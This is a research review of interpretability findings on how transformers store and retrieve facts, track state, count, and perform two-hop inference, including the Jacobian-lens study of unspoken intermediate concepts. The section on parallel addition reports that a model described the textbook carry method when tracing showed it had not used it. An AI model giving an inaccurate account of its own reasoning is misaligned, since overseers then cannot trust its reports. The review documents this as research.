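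A model can become accurate at the training lengths before it can be decompiled into a readable program. After 1,400 training steps, one copying model was 99.9% accurate at those lengths but 81% accurate on the longest inputs, and decompilation failed. Decompilation succeeded on the finished model, which scored 99% on the longest inputs.

The link between generalizing and being decompilable is not exact. When Huang and colleagues trained ten models on a harder copying task, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two models could be decompiled although neither generalized. For all five languages on which a generalizing model could not be decompiled, the method failed at the same step, when it fixed the normalization factor. Some of these models may still have a short program in a form that the method cannot find.

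### What control the recovered programs contain

Every D-RASP program runs all its lines in the same order on every input. The language has no loops or jumps, so their absence from a recovered program is not evidence about the model. Even a transformer that executes programs would have a similar fixed-order description. In Turkcan's Loom, each pass goes through the same eight stages in the same order, and a jump only sets a new value for the program counter. The jump takes effect when the pass repeats and the first stage reads that value.

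Finding control in a recovered program therefore means looking for a variable that determines which operation comes next. The programs contain some of the five features of sequential control, but no such variable.

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens uses an induction head, so it has ordered intermediate results. It also has a form of addressable memory, because it matches on the preceding token and retrieves a different one.

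One recovered program recomputes its state from the whole text so far, where a programmer would expect it to update a counter. Its language consists of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. A conventional program would add 1 to the counter at each opening bracket and subtract 1 at each closing one. The recovered program instead measures what share of the text so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the single start marker. After the start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference between the first two equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. The model repeats this calculation at every position, much as Tzamos's interpreter recomputes its program counter.

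The sorting program keeps its place using the latest number in the visible text. If someone replaced that number with 10, the program would continue with 15, whatever it had written before. Its decision to stop depends on a computed value, as a conditional choice should, but the same five lines run either way. Another program comes closer to switching modes. Its language allows the letters a, b and d until a d appears, and afterwards only b, c or the end. A head detects whether a d has appeared, which determines the set of allowed symbols, but the program follows the same procedure in both cases.

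The choice of language and components also affects how a decision appears in the code. To find the larger of two numbers, a programmer would probably write an if-statement. Zhang, Bi and colleagues instead recovered an arithmetic formula: max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the MLPs, the model learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

In principle, D-RASP can express anything that a single pass of a suitable transformer computes, including more elaborate forms of control such as using a program counter to select an instruction. But the method searches for short programs, and a model with many alternative operations would probably need a long one. Such a model would then count as a failure, along with models that have learned a collection of heuristics.

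One of the failures involves the simplest kind of state update. In this language of 0s, 1s and 2s, a string may end only if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Tracking this is the same as storing a bit that 0 and 1 overwrite and 2 leaves unchanged. The model was perfect at every length tested, but decompilation failed. Huang and colleagues note that C-RASP, a closely related language based on counting, cannot express this task. D-RASP also has position variables, which might let it express the task, so the limits of D-RASP may not be the only obstacle.

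Decompiling models into a language with loops could show more about their control structures. *ALTA* compiles programs into looped transformers, so it would be a natural target for decompiling trained looped models. The tasks would also have to change, because none of those Huang and colleagues used requires a model to choose between different procedures.

### The distance to full-size language models

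The decompiled models have one to four layers, at most 256 dimensions and vocabularies of around 150 tokens or fewer, and each performs a single task. They also encode position with a method that most current language models no longer use. Under Huang and colleagues' formula for program length, the program for even the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would start at more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but nobody knows whether what remained would be readable. A table like A would have 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

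Normalization may be a smaller problem. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Luca Baroni and colleagues removed it from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, with little loss of performance. Huang's group doubts that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that the model contains short programs for particular tasks, and point to induction heads as a likely example.

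Language models may also take over some of the work of reading weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra worked out the strategy of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. They had its weights and the game's source code but could not run the network. Both found that it ignores the bricks. GPT-5.6 Sol also translated a Breakout network into code that made the same move in every game state, but Astra had written that network's weights without training. The two best networks that language models wrote this way used only 4% and 6% of their possible weights, mostly with large values. A network trained on the same game used nearly all of its possible weights, with a typical size of 0.08.

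## How pretrained models store, find and update information

A full-size language model is too large to decompile, so researchers study one type of behaviour at a time. They propose a procedure, predict how the model's answer would change if one of the procedure's variables changed, and test the prediction with activation patching. Many of these studies concern facts given in the prompt, such as who is holding what or which object is in which box. To answer a question, the model has to find the right fact and sometimes account for later changes to it.

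### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, built short stories in which two people each fill a container without seeing what the other does. One might read:

- Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer.
- Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee.
- What does Carla believe the cup contains?

The model processes the story before it receives the question. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct labels the facts as it reads and finds the right one when the question arrives. They call this mechanism a *lookback*.

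In a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to a token that also holds something the model may need later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. The pointer forms an attention head's query, and the address forms a key. Because both come from the same source, the query matches the key, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

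In this story the reference information consists of *ordering IDs*, internal codes for the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the containers and drinks have codes of their own. The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question:

1. As it reads the story, the model copies the codes for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". They form an address there, and the payload is the code for "second drink".
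2. As it reads the question, the model copies the codes for Carla and the cup to the final token. These pointers match the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves the code for "second drink".
3. The retrieved code then acts as a pointer itself. It matches the same code at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

### Separating the pointer from the word

In an ordinary story, a pointer to "coffee" and the word "coffee" lead to the same answer. To tell these apart, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. The answer to the same question is then "tea", the first drink. They copied the final token's activations from the run on the second story into the run on the original, one layer at a time.

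Copying the activations at layer 56 or later made the model answer "tea", so those activations contained the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. A pointer to the first drink would produce this answer, because the first drink in the original story is beer.

To find the addresses, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the story's two sentences. They then replaced the activations for "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with those for the same words in the reversed story. The words were identical, so only their codes could differ. In layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". The pointer still specified the second character and object, but the codes for these were now at "beer".

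A third experiment changed the codes at their source, the character and container tokens, while holding the drink tokens fixed. This changed the pointer but not the address, and the answer again became "beer", this time in layers 20 to 34. Without holding the drink tokens fixed, the effect disappears because the pointer and the address change together and still match.

The model behaved similarly when the story said whether one character could observe the other. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions into one in which the character could not. Copying only the activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both. This would be expected if the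 model matches a pointer to an address, because copying only one set would leave an address from one run and a pointer from the other.

Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how the model reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does. The stories had only two characters, so the experiments can't distinguish "second" from "last".

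### What the codes match and where they transfer

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examined how individual attention heads match queries to keys. The prompts placed nine items in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. In the heads that found the right box, queries and keys shared two sets of directions. One set, with two or three dimensions, encoded the item's place in the list, and the other, with nine or ten, encoded which item it was. Swapping the keys' components along both sets of directions between the correct box and another box moved most of the attention to the other box. Swapping the components along only one set moved less attention, and swapping those along random directions had a negligible effect. The two sets did not account for the whole attention score, so these heads also match on something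 else.

If a pointer is separate from its value, it should also work in a different text. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the activations at the last token of the prompt changed when a question switched from the first fact in a list to the second. He then added the average change over many lists to the activations for a new list with different names and contents. If the new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", this should make the model answer a question about Petra with "amaranth".

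With lists of four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer in at most 0.01% of cases. The added vector came from other lists and contained nothing about amaranth, so the model must have retrieved the word from the new text.

The code follows the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and the activations for a question about Carol resembled those for other second facts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar code stayed stable when later mentions of the same entities changed order, which suggests that it records the order in which they first appear.

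### Three ways to find the same fact

Order alone works well for two or three facts but not for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other methods. They designed pairs of texts in which each method would give a different answer. In shortened form:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. What does Tim love?
- Altered: Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. What does Ann love?

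They copied the activations at the last token of the altered version into the run on the original text, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer.

| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem caused by the direction of attention. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes before "tea", so it cannot receive information from it. When the question is "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot find "Tim" by looking for a token labelled with "tea". It has to get a direct pointer to "Tim" in an earlier step.

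The copied activations might have contained the answer "pie" instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the altered text so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the original text. Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod" when they copied the activations from before retrieval, but it did when they copied them from one layer later. The earlier activations therefore held a pointer to "cod" rather than the word itself, and the pointer had no target in the original text.

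In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted tended to come from groups near the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues captured this with a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

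Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with l and r.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted these quantities to part of the data, then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on the rest, using a similarity measure from 0 to 1. The full formula scored about 0.95. A version that used only position, with no spread to neighbouring groups, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

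Zhou's measurements suggest that position is unreliable in the middle because the codes for later facts lie closer together than those for the first two. The closer a code was to its nearest neighbour, the less often the added vector reached the intended fact. Addresses in a conventional computer don't have this problem, since cell 10 is as distinct from cell 11 as from cell 500.

### Boxes whose contents change

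The facts in these lists do not change after the model reads them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which objects move. Each prompt describes seven boxes, changes their contents, and asks about one of them. In a shortened example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1 and the jar in Box 2. Three instructions then put a watch into Box 1, take the jar out of Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the correct continuation lists the peach, the watch and the apple. A conventional program would update a record of every box at each instruction. Tang and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, or wait until they know which box the question is about and then collect the relevant facts. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and ran further experiments on Gemma-2-2B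 and Llama-3.1-70B.

They trained two sets of probes on the activations at the final "the", where the model is about to name the first object. The global probes predicted which of the seven boxes contained a given object, or that none did. The local probes predicted only whether the object was in the box the question was about.

| Probe | Accuracy at chance | Best accuracy in CodeLlama-13B on objects the prompt mentions |
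|---|---|---|
| Global: where is this object? | about 0.12 | below 0.3 |
| Local: is it in this box? | about 0.5 | near 0.9 |

The global probes beat chance, but they were far too inaccurate for the final token to contain a usable record of all seven boxes. The local figure overstates how well the probes work, because most objects in a prompt are not in the queried box and a probe can score well by usually answering "no". The local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive answers were correct, so the box's contents were partly readable. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast between global and local probes.

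Despite a low global score at the last token, the model might still record each box's contents where the text last mentions that box. Wu and colleagues' variable-binding model seemed to store values at separate lines in this way. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box number in each instruction for that box's contents so far. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects present, and 13% of their positive answers were correct. However, they used only the last layer, whose output is not available to later tokens. A running record that later tokens use would have to be in an earlier layer, so this test is weaker than the one at the final token.

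Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel once it has the question. If it worked through the changes in order, one layer after another, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. The team found that both became readable at around the same depth, even when they considered only prompts the model had answered correctly.

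Experiments on individual attention heads support this. When an instruction puts the watch into Box 1, heads at that mention of the box collect the watch's position in the text. Heads at the "1" in the question retrieve this position, others pass it to the final token, and a last group uses it to attend to "watch" and raise that word's score. This is a form of lookback. The peach, which was in the box from the start, reaches the answer through partly different heads, but the model encodes both objects' positions in the same directions and middle layers. In effect, the model adds the watch to the answer without first finding the box's old contents.

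### A removal tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to explain, because the model has to leave out a word that appears in the prompt. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of possible next words with and without a "remove" instruction. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the prompt but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the instruction was about a different box from the one in the question.

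Probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number. Tang and colleagues then erased the signal from each place in turn. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not, even though the probes were more accurate there. The model therefore appears to use a tag that marks the jar as gone without specifying that it was removed from Box 2.

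Such a tag is good enough for the original task, where each object appears only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out. The last column shows how often erasing the tag at the best single layer brought the object back after the model had failed.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, 13B / 70B | Object restored, 13B / 70B |
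|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

These failures are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since the existing tests had not revealed them. The repair is only partial, and it works least well in the third situation, where the model must also account for the order of the two instructions. Llama-3.1-70B almost always handled that situation correctly, so it must have some way to prioritize the later instruction. It could do this by attending to the most recent mention of the peach, without keeping an updated record.

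CodeLlama-13B was also poor at the task, which is another reason for caution. When the box was not empty, it listed the complete contents correctly at most 28.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B got 91% right after a single change when the prompt included two worked examples, but 29% without examples, and the probes used prompts without examples. A model that tracks the boxes reliably might use a different method.

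### A count that is readable but not used where it is read

In the box task, the model can look up the answer because the prompt names every object. It can't do this when counting a row of identical items, because no token contains the total. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models rows such as a, a, a and asked for the exact number. The models typically lost count at about 50 items, and the best model kept count up to 627.

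Dai and Fan then looked for the count inside six open-weight models. In every model, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt could read the count at all four depths they tested, most accurately in the early layers. They moved the activations along the probe's direction to values that represented other counts. The answer stayed the same almost everywhere, although some edits were large. In one model, a change of 20 counts moved the activations by 57% of the distance between two real count states.

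The last token carries the answer by the end of the network. When Dai and Fan replaced all its final-layer activations with those from a row of a different length, each model began its answer with the first digit of the other row's count in all 20 trials. The directions that changed the answer were those the model uses to produce number words, and they worked the same way when the task was to copy a number or look one up. The probe's direction varies with the count but does not determine what the model writes.

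The usable count was earlier, in the activations at the items. In three of the six models, shifting the count at every item position changed the answer, but only when the shift was made in middle layers. In Gemma-4-26B, shifting the count by one item changed the answer by about half an item on average. In the other three models, the answer hardly changed.

Another experiment tested whether a model would continue from an altered count. Suppose a row has 20 items, and the activations at its last few items are replaced with those from a row of 30. If five more items follow, a model that recounts the text should answer 25, while one that continues from the transplanted count should answer 35. Dai and Fan replaced the activations at the last eight items in gpt-oss-20b, from layer 8 upwards, and the model continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 new cases. Replacing the activations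 at four items or fewer had no effect. In Gemma-4-26B, the method required replacing activations at twelve items and worked exactly in 9 of 20 cases. In gpt-oss-120b, it worked in 7 of 18.

This nearly meets the test for a state update, because later items build on the edited value. However, the count is spread over eight to twelve items instead of being in one place. Each new item could also read the transplanted counts directly and add its own distance from them, without the count passing from item to item.

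Dai and Fan applied the same method to a task in which objects swap locations. They gave Gemma-4-26B histories of two swaps and replaced its activations for the second swap with those from a history with a different first swap. The text of the second swap was identical in both, so any effect of the other first swap had to come from the activations. The model gave the locations from the other history in 28% to 59% of its answers, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers put back the original activations. It still reported the first swap correctly every time. The activations for the latest swap therefore contain some of the accumulated state, at least in this model. Its tracking was also fragile, as accuracy for objects moved in the last swap was at least 88% after two swaps but between 40% and 71% after four.

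### Why the shuffling models behaved differently

The evidence for addressable memory is strong. In several model families, researchers have redirected a pointer and made the model retrieve whatever was stored at the new location. The addresses are less exact than a processor's, and models usually combine more than one kind of address.

Most of the evidence suggests that pretrained models do not update state step by step. In the box task, the models seem to keep no running record of the boxes, and they do not apply the changes one by one after the question arrives. Counting and location-swap tasks provide some evidence that a model stores a value and builds on it at later tokens, but only in some of the models. All these tasks require the model to find or total something, so they do not test whether it tracks its place in a sequence of steps or chooses what to do based on a condition.

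The shuffling models of Li, Guo and Andreas did not work step by step either, but they combined successive changes into summaries. Tang and colleagues did not find such summaries in the box task, and they suspect that the wording of the instructions explains most of the difference. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names the object and its destination, so the last instruction about the apple is enough to locate it. "Swap places 1 and 2" names no object, and what it moves depends on every earlier shuffle. In complexity-theory terms, the box task mainly requires overwriting, which a few layers can handle however long the sequence is, while shuffling requires composing the successive swaps.

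Training may also matter, because the shuffling models received the correct arrangement after every shuffle, which ordinary text seldom provides. The box task also puts the question at the end, so the model does not need to work out the contents of a particular box earlier.

Dai and Fan's swaps help separate these explanations. The swaps name locations rather than objects, and the question comes at the end, yet Gemma-4-26B carried part of the state forward without training on the task. This fits the explanation based on wording and suggests that short histories don't require special training. A more direct test would reword the box task so that the instructions name only boxes, such as "Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2", and then look for the contents in the middle layers at each instruction.

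## Multi-step inference within a single forward pass

In the tasks with boxes, lists and counts, the prompt contained every fact the model needed. Other questions depend on facts learned in training, and sometimes one fact supplies the subject of the next. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this *two-hop reasoning* and Texas the *bridge entity*. A model that answers immediately has to reach "Austin" in one forward pass, without first writing "Texas".

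A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could arrive at Austin in at least three ways. It could compute Texas in its middle layers and use that result to compute Austin in later ones. It could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, which often occur together in text. Or it could compute a general association with Texas and a preference for capital cities in parallel, and add the two. Only the first way produces intermediate results in order.

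### Tracing the Dallas question

In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team traced this question through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team replaced the model's MLPs with a larger substitute whose units, called *features*, mostly respond to one recognizable concept each. It then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others on that prompt and diagrammed the results as an *attribution graph*. In the graph, features for Dallas and for "state" activated features for Texas, which combined with features that favour naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

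The graph describes a substitute model and may misrepresent the original, so the team also changed the original model's activations. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model output "Sacramento", and features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". The later step therefore looks up the capital of whichever state the middle layers represent. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorized association alongside the two-step route.

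The team reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attribution graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

### Parallel addition and planned rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but tracing showed no such sequence. Each path runs through successive layers, but neither uses the other's result until the end.

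The same work found that the model plans rhymes. When the first line ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a different line that ended in "habit". The planned rhyme affects a word several forward passes later and the words that lead up to it, whereas the intermediate result in the Dallas question affects only the next token. The plan is a stored goal, though, and does not record which step of the writing is current.

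### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

A model may correctly answer which state contains Dallas and what the capital of Texas is, yet get the combined question wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this failure in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from random weights on 40,000 invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them. The other 5% appeared in two-hop questions only during the test. The last column gives results for a looped version of the model.

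| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in combination | Practised in combination | Perfect | 100% |
| Learned only singly | Practised in combination | Learned late in training | 97% |
| Practised in combination | Learned only singly | Near chance | 97% |
| Learned only singly | Learned only singly | Near chance | 84% |

The first hop did not cause the failure. The logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5. Late in training, the model still answered correctly when Zhang and colleagues replaced the entity's representation at that layer with a representation of the same entity from a different fact, even one the model had learned only in isolation.

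The second hop failed because the fact was stored in the wrong layers. When a model learns the capital of Texas as a single fact, the lower layers retrieve "Austin" from the input "Texas", and the upper layers only convert this result into an output. For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced nearly everything the upper layers did. In the combined question, "Texas" first appears at around layer 5, above the layers that store its capital. The upper layers can retrieve the capital only if they learned that fact as a second hop during training.

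Looping the model fixed most of this. The looped version passes its activations through the same four layers twice, so the bridge entity returns to the layers that hold the second fact. Training also raised the cosine similarity between a bridge entity's representation at layer 5 and the same entity's representation at layer 1 from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. A looped model of the same type scored 79% and 66% on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, in the two cases where the unlooped model had failed on invented facts.

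A conventional program would use one look-up routine for both hops, but an ordinary transformer needs another copy of the knowledge in its later layers. Large models have many more layers and are trained on facts in more varied combinations, which may supply some of these copies. Even so, Eden Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that pretrained models sometimes identify the bridge entity too late for the second hop. Copying a representation from a later layer into an earlier one corrected many of the errors.

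### Whether harder questions use more layers

In 2025, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts tested several families of open models, including Llama and Qwen, and found that questions with more hops did not shift computation to later layers. If each hop took its own group of layers, extra hops should have caused such a shift. Layers in the second half of a model contributed much less to later computation than those in the first half, and mostly refined the prediction for the current token. Larger models seemed to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding new kinds.

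This result is compatible with a two-step route, because a fixed band of layers could handle two hops and fail at five. But it is evidence against the idea that models routinely add steps to a serial procedure when a problem needs them. Research on propositional logic in January 2026 found that a model worked in stages but also returned to the given facts in late layers. A model that can access its premises in late layers does not have to pass every conclusion from one stage to the next.

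### How the Jacobian lens reads unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of the intermediate results that models compute without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their hypothesis came from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialized brain processes work in parallel and share a small amount of selected information through a common channel.

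Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, looks for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either now or later. Suppose we nudge the residual stream h(l, t) at layer l and token t. The nudge changes the last layer's output at that token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how much each number in the output changes for a small change in each number of h(l, t). Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

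J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(l) and then apply the model's own final normalization and unembedding, W:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) h))

This produces a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves h unchanged. Averaging over many prompts is the important step because it separates a general tendency to output "spider" from effects specific to the current prompt.

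The tuned lens also fits a map for each layer, but it learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A fitted predictor includes whatever the model is likely to work out next. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further work, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

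Each word in the vocabulary has one J-lens vector per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues call sparse combinations of these vectors the *J-space*. About 25 vectors are active above chance at a typical moment, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth, they are often words for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. After that, they show the next token.

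The lens can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also does not show how the words are related, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not establish that the model has connected the eight to the legs.

### Intermediate steps that appear in order

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. At the last token of the prompt, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers, which matches the order of the calculation. However, all three numbers rose together in earlier layers and separated only at around 71% of the depth, so the model may begin later steps before earlier ones are complete.

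Nanda points out that the study sampled 25 layers, so the boundaries between steps are less certain than they look in the graph. He also gives weight to a check that did not use the lens, in which number directions calculated from average differences in activations appeared in the same bands of layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching at these depths also affects the calculation. A direct test of the chain would replace the 21 with 30 and look for 60, followed by an answer of 67.

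Gurnee and colleagues made replacements of this kind on factual questions. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each J-lens vector the activation contains, c(spider) and c(ant), and swap the two amounts:

h′ = h + [c(ant) − c(spider)] v(spider) + [c(spider) − c(ant)] v(ant)

The swap exchanges two amounts in the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, so amounts of 3 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 3. The model normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but after the swap it answered "6". Across 50 two-hop questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

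The "spider" vector might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly, without a second step. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped answers, such as "8" and "6", at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the concept swap had worked by changing the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

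They also tested whether the J-space had a special role or was one of several equally good places to intervene. For 90 questions, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the representation's variance.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
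| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers converting it back into the J-space form.

One representation can also serve several operations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, gives an example in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency to match China. In the full test of 16 such operations, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors.

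The rhyme experiment gave a similar result to the one from 2025. After a line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light" at the planning stage, the line ended "morning light", so the plan also determined the word before the rhyme.

### What the model loses without these representations

*Ablation* removes part of a model's activity to see what stops working. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was already likely to output, so that any loss would come from reasoning and not from an inability to say the answer. They compared the ablated Sonnet 4.5 with an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

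| Little or no loss | Below the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Open trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and a letter-substitution cipher |
| Finding the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The abilities the model lost mostly require it to produce something from a concept it has inferred, while those it kept mostly require it to choose or locate an answer. This division does not simply separate multi-step tasks from single-step ones, since the model also lost the ability to answer open trivia questions, which may need only one fact.

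Swaps on a Spanish passage show the same division more precisely. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in every case, so a reading, like a probe's, doesn't prove that the model is using the information.

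Some information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Sonnet 4.5 has to track line length to break lines at the right width, yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it continued a text. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line contained, and they appeared most often when it was asked which letter that number begins with. To answer the second question, the model has to use the number in a further operation without ever writing it. Changing the count from the forties to the sixties changed the letter from F to S but did not move the line breaks.

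### A serial stage or a shared format

Representations that many components can read are useful for serial reasoning, but they could exist without a single process that handles them one after another. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory behind the study, favour the serial interpretation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the layers "do implement serial computations", with mental arithmetic as the example, and suggest that depth could play the role that time plays in the brain. They say the main difference is that loops between brain regions can sustain a thought, while a forward pass runs once and ends.

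Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on AI consciousness, separate three claims in their response. The first is that a model has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. The second is that these representations form a *stream*, in which the current contents help determine what comes next through shared mechanisms. The third is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, with a bottleneck that connects specialized modules. They accept that the study establishes the first claim. They see signs of a stream in the arithmetic and spider examples but are not convinced, because separate mechanisms could handle different kinds of content. They add that the lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so the directions' wide effects are less surprising than they seem.

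The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copy J-space contents most strongly and faithfully. In a test where the model had to report a concept inserted into its activations, disabling these heads cut its success rate from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues object that the heads were selected by their average scores, so each may carry only part of the J-space.

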